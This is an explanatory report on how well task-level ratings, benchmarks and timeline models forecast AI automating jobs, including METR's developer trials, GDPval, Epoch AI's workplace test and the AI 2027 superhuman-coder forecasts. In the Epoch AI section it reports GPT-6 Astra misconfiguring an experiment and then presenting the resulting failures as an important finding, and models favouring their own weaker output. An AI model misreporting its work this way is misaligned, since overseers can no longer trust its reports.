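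| Average score for AI agents, OpenAI's model | 40.9 | 38.9 |
| Average score for AI agents, Google's model | 42.7 | 33.7 |
| Average correlation with the other two models, change from first stage to agents | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Correlation with use, change from first stage to reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with use, change from first stage to agents | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Splitting the tasks raised every model's average score, and the models agreed with one another less about the changes. The ratings made in parts tracked use slightly better, but the difference almost disappears in the last row, and for OpenAI's model the whole-task ratings did slightly better. When the researchers put both sets of ratings into one regression, only the ratings made in parts kept any predictive value, but a small advantage can be enough to produce that result when two predictors are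 so similar.

This comparison meets some of the conditions for a fair test, since the same raters judged the same tasks both ways and there were many outcomes. But the effort wasn't equal, because the models answered three prompts about the subtasks and only one about the whole. More importantly, the raters were language models, the "whole" was a single task instead of a job, and the outcome was AI use. The result is weak evidence that a finer split adds little accuracy once a rater already has a fairly specific task to judge.

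### Measured speed-ups, and a slowdown

Because Eloundou's rubric is based on time saved, experiments that time people at work can test it more directly than surveys of AI use. Epoch AI found that the work in several such case studies was rated highly exposed under the rubric. For example, customer support agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and management consultants developing product ideas with AI worked 25% faster and did better work.

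These results support the ratings in that AI does save time, but the savings are smaller than the ratings imply. A label of E1 or E2 means that AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half, while a 14% rise in productivity cuts it by only about 12%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the typical gain in field experiments at 15–30%. Eloundou and colleagues expected real savings to fall short of their raters' estimates, which is one reason they set the threshold as high as half.

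The rating for programming should have been among the safest predictions, because the rubric lists writing code that follows complex instructions as an example of E1. The AI-testing organisation METR tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

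The developers estimated beforehand how long their tasks would take with and without AI. Experts in economics and in machine learning also predicted the result.

| | Minutes with AI, for work that takes 100 without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it slowed the developers down. The developers knew the tasks, the code and their own habits, yet their forecasts were off by a factor of almost 1.6. Their estimates just after doing the work were still off by a factor of 1.5. Because all three groups erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts would not have come close to the right answer. The developers also kept using the tools that slowed them down, which is another reason not to treat use as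 evidence of what AI can do.

The trial involved only 16 people, all experts on large, mature projects. In an earlier experiment that Epoch AI describes, programmers using the assistant Copilot wrote a small web server from scratch 55% faster than a control group. A list of tasks might well have a single entry for the work in both studies, since both involved writing code. A one-line task description leaves out features that seem to matter, such as how well the programmer knows the project and how strict its standards are. Raters have to imagine these features, and even careful raters can imagine them differently.

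A speed-up is also different from the capability most forecasts are about. The trial measured how AI changed the working time of people who stayed in charge. That provides little evidence about when AI could do the same tasks without them.

The trial that found a slowdown used older AI tools. METR started a second trial in 2025 with newer ones. For developers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

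The true speed-up was probably larger. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused the control condition, which required working without it. The trial therefore lost some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR concluded that AI had probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, but it couldn't say by how much and is redesigning the study.

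Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Dominski and colleagues report that the number of people using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each week doubled between 1 January and mid-February 2026, though the first trial showed that developers will use AI even when it slows them down.

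## From tasks AI can do to jobs AI can do

A panel could judge every task on a clerk's list correctly and still be wrong about the job, because the list may leave out some of the work and because the tasks have to fit together. Benchmarks of professional work help to separate these errors from misjudged tasks, because they measure what AI can do instead of asking people to guess. If AI scores well on a job's tasks but can't do the job, the error must be in the step from tasks to jobs.

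### Two benchmarks of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. The occupations are among the largest by total pay in nine big sectors of the US economy, and at least 60% of the tasks in each occupation are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's tasks, based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The AI gets the request and any files it needs, and makes one attempt. Other professionals then compare its work with a human expert's, without labels showing which is which.

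The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and graders judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

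*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two. The table uses the paper's figures, except for the 2025 scores, which come from the benchmarks' developers.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts devised | Real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, product art, web design |
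| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | Graders find the AI's work at least as good |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* has since listed a top score of 79.9% on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Mercor, which also develops its own benchmarks, may grade differently from OpenAI, so the increase since February could be larger or smaller than it looks.

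The Index's 4% is probably out of date. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, the best score in February was 30%. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October, now scores 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. The Index tests different skills, so its scores may not have risen as fast, but a February score is weak evidence of how well models perform in December.

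### Why 74% and 4% are so far apart

Most of the gap could come from differences in the benchmarks' grading and in the length and kind of work they test, rather than from the difference between doing tasks and doing jobs.

Differences in grading probably explain the least of the gap in scores, because both benchmarks use nearly the same grading question and count a tie as a success. However, GDPval's graders reward appearance as well as accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 came first partly because its documents and slides looked good. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set on a date that has passed, so an AI with web access can look up what happened next. This can't account for more than about five points of the gap.

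GDPval's expert graders also often disagree, with two graders giving the same verdict 71% of the time. If every verdict were yes or no and the graders made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work was always worse than the human's would then score 18%, and a model that matched the human on 87% of tasks would score only 74%. Unreliable grading pulls scores towards 50%, so correcting for it would widen the gap between the two February scores. The calculation is rough because graders could also call a tie.

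Length matters more. An Index project takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project consisted of four seven-hour pieces, and AI had an independent 74% chance of matching the human on each, it would have a 30% chance of matching the human on all four. That is less than half the GDPval score but still far above 4%.

Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of work. The Index includes only projects that graders can judge by looking or listening, which favours multimedia, and AI models are weaker at that than at text. The agents also had poor tools and little time. Some used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run popular programs such as Photoshop, and in the first evaluations the agents had little suitable software and only an hour for each project. The developers later installed more programs and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

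Nobody has had the same graders judge both sets of work, so these shares can't be exact. The gap is also weak evidence about whether AI that can do tasks can do jobs, because neither benchmark tests a job. In both, someone has already decided what needs doing, gathered the material and written the brief. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change how people do their jobs without automating them from end to end.

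### Trying to automate Epoch AI

Epoch AI has run a test that comes closer to a real job, because the tasks, files and standards all come from one workplace. It grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, who gave the best AI agents of the time tasks that he did regularly (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). The agents failed all of them, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

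In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI scored the results against the criteria it uses for its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

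Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong (2026) reports the second round, held in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People again graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

AI's work can average 82% and still have a pass rate of zero, because on nearly all of Epoch AI's tasks it could be mostly right and still need a person to repair it. Upwork accounted for this when grading its own test, which used 322 completed client jobs. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a job counted as complete only if the AI met every criterion that experts had marked as critical or important.

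Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to decide what was worth doing or what a result meant. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from, but made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

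In November, the models settled for first attempts and old ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness when they have to check that output.

The test is small, and it may be harsh, because the models had a single attempt, while a new employee whose first chart was cluttered would get comments and try again. Epoch AI's staff also do an unusual kind of work, so we can't tell from the results how AI would do in an insurance office. The results are still better evidence about jobs than either benchmark, because the models had to find some of the context themselves.

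### More code, few more releases

Software shows what can happen when AI speeds up one part of a job. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple model shows how both figures could be right. Suppose coding takes a share *c* of the work behind a release, AI makes coding *s* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

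time per release = (1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *s*

A rise of 180% makes *s* 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, the time per release has to fall to 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, of what it was. That happens if coding is about 36% of the work. The other 64% would be tasks such as deciding what to build and reviewing and testing the code. With that split, releases could rise by no more than about 56%, even if AI made coding instantaneous.

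The model is only one possible explanation. The 180% is the top of a range, developers may now write more code for each release, and some of the new code may never have been meant for release. The number of releases also depends on how much software people want. But a forecaster who had predicted the rise in coding perfectly and assumed that releases would grow at the same rate would have overestimated their growth by a factor of six.

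### Work that isn't on the list

Task lists are worst at capturing the work of choosing what to do, coordinating with other people, and checking the result. AI researchers may have had this work in mind when they gave later dates for jobs than for tasks. For example, a shipping clerk might notice that two orders have the same address and ask whether one is a mistake. That is useful work, but it would be hard to say which of the ten O*NET tasks it belongs to.

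GDPval deliberately leaves out much of this work. It excludes tasks that require confidential personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that workers often have to put effort into finding out what a task involves. When they gave a model less context about the task, its performance fell.

Even a large benchmark covers only some of the work that people do. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that, in one comparison of benchmarks, GDPval covers the most, at 47.8% of all work activities, and all of them together cover 56.5%. A high score on the tasks that researchers found practical to test is little evidence of how well AI can do the rest. The untested work is unlikely to be a random sample, since work that is hard to write down and grade may also be hard to train AI on.

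Surveys of workers are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites Epoch's polling, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. But in Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1%. Somebody still decided to delegate these tasks, and presumably looked at the results.

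### Errors along a chain

Work that consists of many steps can fail even if AI is good at each one. If a project has 20 steps and AI has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 20 right about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). With 100 steps, that falls to about 5%.

The 54% is based on the assumption that the steps are independent. As with the clerk's tasks, the true figure depends on how much the failures overlap. It could be anywhere from 40% to 97%, and testing each step separately can't show where in that range it falls.

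Such tests can also miss mistakes that carry over from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra might have interpreted sound experimental results correctly, but its own earlier mistake had spoiled the results it was interpreting. A benchmark that supplied clean data for the interpretation step would have recorded a success.

Checking has a large effect for the same reason. If someone corrects two-thirds of the errors before the next step, the reliability of each step rises from 97% to 99%, and the reliability of the whole project rises from 54% to 82%. Without checking, AI would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to complete 90% of projects.

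A single weak step can matter more than all the others. In one of the Index's set-ups, agents made videos with Google's Veo 3, which had trouble showing written text correctly. An agent could plan a product video well, follow the brief and still deliver a video that no client would accept because the text in it was wrong. Making its planning more reliable, from 97% to 100%, would hardly have helped.

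### What to use instead of an average

Several researchers have proposed formulas that account for weak steps. To see how much the choice of formula matters, suppose an analyst's job has five tasks, and a panel correctly judges the chance that AI can do each one to a professional standard.

| Task | Share of working time | Chance that AI can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | 30% | 95% |
| Analyse it | 25% | 95% |
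| Write the report | 25% | 90% |
| Choose the question | 10% | 40% |
| Check the conclusions | 10% | 50% |

The next table combines these figures in four ways, first with the full list and then with a list that leaves out choosing and checking.

| Rule | All five tasks | Without choosing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 74% | 93% |
| Average weighted by working time | 84% | 93% |
| Minimum | 40% | 90% |
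| Product | 16% | 81% |

Weighting tasks by time makes the forecast for the whole job worse here, because the difficult tasks take up little of the day. Time shares are the right weights for estimating how much of the analyst's working time AI could save, as in the calculation about software releases, but not for judging whether AI could do the job without the analyst.

The second column matters more than the choice of rule, because no rule can account for a task that nobody judged. With the short list, even the product gives AI an 81% chance of doing the job, when the true figure is at most 40%.

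Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, give each task the automation score of its lowest-scoring work activity. They had four language models rate 2,087 work activities from O*NET on how well AI agents can perform them and how much harm a failure could do. A formula turns each pair of ratings into a score between 0 and 1. However capable AI is, the score can't exceed 0.3 if a failure could lead to a lawsuit, and it is 0 if a failure could injure or kill someone. If four of a task's five activities score 1 and the fifth scores 0, the task scores 0, even though the average is 0.8.

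This is stricter than most exposure scores, and only 41 of the 923 occupations score 0.6 or more. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71. But Gao and Huang apply the minimum only within tasks. They score an occupation by averaging its task scores, weighted by importance. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, nine scored 1 and one scored 0, therefore gets 0.9, even though they argue that a single failure can ruin the whole process.

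As with the clerk's ten tasks, the minimum is also only an upper limit on the chance that AI can do everything. Tasks that O*NET links to more activities are more likely to include a low score, even if the work is no harder. And because the scores include the risk of lawsuits and injuries, they measure willingness to use AI as well as capability, so two jobs can both score zero for different reasons, as dishwashers and oral surgeons do.

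Gao and Huang varied their assumptions about risk and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed, with correlations above 0.98. But they used the same rules for combining scores each time, so the comparison doesn't test those rules.

*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, instead builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's theory, a product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so poor work on one task reduces the value of good work on the others.

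Gans and Goldfarb add that workers have limited time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose a job has five tasks and a worker does each at a quality of 0.8, so the product of the five qualities is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A machine can do one of the tasks at 0.7. If nothing else changes, using the machine lowers the product to 0.29. But if the extra time lets the worker raise the other four to 0.85, the product rises to 0.37, so using the machine improves the result even though it does its task worse than the worker would.

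Whether a task will be automated depends on which other tasks machines have already taken over, so a forecaster can't judge each task on its own. Workers can also become more valuable as machines take over more of their job, because the rest of the job depends on the few tasks they still do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, adding up the exposure of each task will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

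The model describes what firms would do with machines of a given quality, but not when machines will reach that quality. Using it also requires a number for how much each task's quality affects the product, which O*NET doesn't supply.

### When the job changes

All these rules combine a fixed list of tasks, but automation changes the list. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerise forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen 39%, while their numbers have fallen 32%. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13%, and their numbers have risen 175%.

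Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with harder problems that fewer people were qualified to handle. In warehouses, scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and stocking, which many more people could do. Forecasts that gave both jobs the same share of automatable tasks could have been correct without showing whether more or fewer people would qualify for each job.

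The pattern holds more widely in Autor and Thompson's data, which cover 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. Wages rose by 18% when the expertise required by an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation. They measure expertise indirectly, by how specialised the vocabulary in the task descriptions is, and their results are about pay and employment, not capability. The job title "inventory clerk" meant a different set of tasks by the end of the period, which is the important point for a capability forecast.

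New occupations cause a related problem. Data scientists now top Gao and Huang's ranking, but Frey and Osborne couldn't have included them among the 702 occupations they scored in 2013, because US statistical agencies didn't recognise data scientists as an occupation until 2018.

The same thing has already happened on a small scale at Epoch AI. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

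### The case for expecting jobs to follow quickly

There are two good reasons to think AI could be able to do whole jobs soon after it can do most of their tasks, although the argument so far suggests a long delay.

AI developers don't build a separate machine for each task. A new general model can improve at choosing, coordinating and checking all at once, and small gains in reliability have large effects on long chains of steps. Some of the missing abilities may also be easy to add. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work carefully, without changing the model itself, the share of agents that looked at images of their own documents rose from 15% to 97%, and graders preferred the results five percentage points more often. At Epoch AI, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.

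In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that people can do on a computer. He finds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. But he points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

Epoch AI's results also give a reason to doubt that the missing abilities will all arrive together. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on its index of general capability, but they scored 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. If one general ability determined how well a model does a job, the two models should have done about equally well on that work.

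The other reason is that firms don't have to wait until AI can do a job as it exists today. Upwork's test included only fixed-price jobs with a clear scope, and a firm can reorganise its work into tasks more like those. In the invented example, choosing the question and checking the conclusions take up 20% of an analyst's time. If AI could do everything else, one analyst could in principle do those two tasks for five reports in the time it now takes to produce one. The actual number would probably be lower, because Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time checking as AI does more of the work.

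If a firm went from five analysts to two in this way, three jobs would be gone even though AI couldn't do any of them. A forecast that AI can't yet do an analyst's job would still be correct, but it would have badly misled the three analysts if they had taken it to mean that their own jobs were safe.

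## Forecasting an automated programmer from its component abilities

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives two forecasts of when AI could do the work of programmers at AI companies. One extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish. The other adds up the time AI needs to gain each ability it still lacks. Both were made for AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied separate estimates.

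The target is a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would gain the equivalent of 90,000 engineers as fast as its best one. The tasks include writing the code for experiments in any of the company's research areas but not deciding which experiments to run, so the target is narrower than an AI researcher's job.

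### Extending the trend

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds a given share of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded on about 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

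Forecasting a date from the trend requires deciding how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was about 250 hours, or a month and a half of full-time work. Lifland's was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work. He raised his estimate to ten years partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as weak feedback, and partly because the people METR timed were less expert than a company's best engineers and less familiar with the code. His forecast from the trend therefore already includes an allowance for missing abilities, combined into a single number.

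Both forecasters gave a 45–50% chance to a steady doubling time, 40–45% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling, and 10% to one that grows. If the horizon has to double *n* times, then

steady: months = 4.5 × *n*

shrinking: months = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 10 | 16 |
| Steady doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
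| Shrinking doubling time | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the shrinking curve AI reaches it only eight months later. The forecasters' simulation also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research, which brought both dates forward. Both medians fell in 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

The "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as writing scripts to train models. Lifland and Jurkovic count it as saturated when AI averages 1.5 on five of its seven tasks, roughly what they think the best human could score in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best of several attempts scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval for the saturation date of September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025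 to November 2026.

Saturating RE-Bench shows only that an AI can handle short, self-contained problems where it can check its score as it works. The forecasters therefore listed seven gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder. The table gives their median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
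| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes across files with over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
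| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had the most data on the time-horizon gap. They guessed that an AI able to saturate RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of a little under three hours, and that an automated programmer would need one of about 90 hours. Closing the gap would take five doublings of about three months each, or about 15 months in total.

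The other estimates are much looser. For weak feedback, Lifland first guessed that AI would lose 1 to 18 months of progress if it could no longer try several times and keep the best-scoring answer. He thought that handicap accounted for only 5–50% of the difficulty of truly vague work. But he also thought an AI capable of month-long projects would already have overcome 50–90% of that difficulty. His final estimate ranged from 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6.

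Jurkovic reasoned that closing the same gap would take 12 to 24 months, and he expected AI to have covered about half of that already. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but his median is 3. He gave a range of 0.5 to 18 months to allow for skills carrying over from easier tasks, and the model sets the median at the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. His low bound of two weeks therefore affected the median as much as his high bound did.

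Each run of the simulation draws one saturation date and a length for each gap, then adds the lengths. It converts the total into calendar time by speeding up progress as AI gets closer to the target. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 8.5, and Jurkovic expected a factor of 5.5. The simulation also slows the growth of computing power from 2029, and subtracts up to about six months because companies have better models than the public does.

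| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final judgement, including outside factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for saturation, so their four-year disagreement comes mainly from the gaps. Weak feedback, large codebases and unlisted gaps account for most of the disagreement. Jurkovic's date is earlier than Lifland's because he expected both faster saturation and shorter gaps.

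FutureSearch then added about a year to its own result. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives the main reasons: governments might intervene, leading companies might suffer setbacks, and they might not make superhuman coders their top priority. The 2033 date therefore depends on what happens with governments and companies as well as on AI capabilities.

### When durations add up, and when they don't

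Adding durations makes sense only if the gaps close one after another. Suppose, as an invented example, that in January 2027 AI can finish month-long projects, and that developers would then need 6 months to make it handle large codebases, 12 months to make it work with weak feedback and 15 months to make it cheap and fast enough. These durations add up to 33 months, which gives October 2029. But if developers can work on all three problems at once without slowing any of them down, the last gap closes after 15 months, in April 2028.

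The sum can still be correct if the forecaster estimates how much of each gap will *remain* when the previous one closes. After 6 months, AI can handle large codebases and needs 6 more months to close the feedback gap. It then needs 3 more to close the gap in cost and speed, for a total of 15 months. Lifland and Jurkovic set up their milestones this way, which is why Lifland discounted his feedback estimate so heavily. The remaining gap is hard to judge, much like the later premises in Carlsmith's chain, and a forecaster who allows too little for overlap will predict too late a date.

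Leaving out a gap has the opposite effect. The entry for "other gaps" is meant to cover omissions, but it makes up only 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. According to the reply, people did once think that an AI that could play chess would have to be generally intelligent, but earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding.

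The errors may not cancel either. FutureSearch gave a longer estimate than Lifland for each of the six gaps after the time horizon, which looks more like one general difference in outlook than six separate disagreements. The simulation partly allows for this by correlating the gap lengths at 0.7, so a run with one long gap tends to have others.

Correlation also affects the median total, which isn't always the sum of the individual medians. If a gap is equally likely to take one, three or nine months, its median is three. Two such gaps have a median total of six months if they always take equally long, but ten months if they are independent. The forecasters' ranges also extend further above the median than below it, so the sums in the table are probably lower than the median totals in the simulation.

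### titotal's criticism and the replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist (titotal, 2025), reported that the forecast's code did not include the fitted RE-Bench curve. The simulation used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said that the curve had informed his range, but the two look very different. The curve was also weak evidence because it assumed that AI scores would level off at around 2.0, and with a ceiling of 1.4 they would never have reached 1.5.

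titotal also objected to the shrinking doubling time. By the formula above, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months however short it was to begin with. Someone who reset the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median date of 2035. Several other curves fit METR's eleven data points about as well, and titotal drew six whose dates range from less than a year away to never.

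The speed-up from AI's own contribution to research affected the forecast more than any single gap. Removing it made Lifland's median in the gaps model four years later. When the formula for this speed-up was run backwards in time, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3–30%.

titotal had less to say about the gaps themselves, but called them guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, with no good way to validate them. At least one was also inconsistent with the rest of the model. Lifland estimated the codebase gap using a three-month doubling time, although in runs with shrinking doublings it would have fallen below two months by then.

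Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the AI 2027 team. They acknowledged some of the mistakes and offered titotal $500, but maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They also called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better. By then, Lifland had changed the model in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, mainly to account for diminishing returns to research. This moved his trend-based forecast from August 2027 to February 2029, and his gaps-based forecast from December 2028 to March 2030.

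More corrections followed in December 2025. A bug in the speed-up formula had made Lifland and Jurkovic's dates about nine months too early. Lifland had also confused cost with the number of agents a company could run. Correcting this mistake would have raised his estimate for the cost and speed gap from 6.9 months to about 8 or 23 months, depending on the data.

### The list of gaps disappears

The same month, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced both methods with a single model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model drops the list of gaps. It estimates when coding will be automated by extending METR's trend to a required horizon and adjusting for changes in computing power, staff and AI's help with research. Its main coding milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is somewhat easier to reach than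 a superhuman coder, so dates for the two aren't directly comparable.

The model still breaks the problem down, but differently. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. It also splits progress into inputs such as labour and computing power. The model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), whose own model has eight. METR found that changing one of the 33, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

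With Lifland's median settings, the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2031, compared with January 2027 under the old trend method in which each doubling took less time than the last. A smaller speed-up from AI's own research accounted for about two years of the five-year difference, more than Lifland's median for any single gap. Changes to other settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each. The AI Futures Project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

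Lifland had already adjusted his forecast in the same direction by intuition. His gaps model gave December 2028, but in April 2025 he chose 2030 as his final forecast because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. He later wrote that 2030 looked more right.

Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two more ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes their programmers.

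A simple version of the uplift method uses three estimates. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

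The full uplift method reintroduces tasks through a setting that describes how difficulty varies across coding tasks, including whether AI still can't do a few of them long after it can do most. The method can therefore account for bottleneck tasks without anyone having to name them.

### What late 2026 can settle

As of December 2026, no company is known to have a superhuman coder, and the median forecast dates have not yet passed. The time horizon is the easiest input to check. Anthropic's Mythos preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, a steady 4.5-month doubling time would have given about two hours by then, and a shrinking doubling time about two and a half. AI was slightly ahead of the forecast, although METR had revised its measurements in the meantime.

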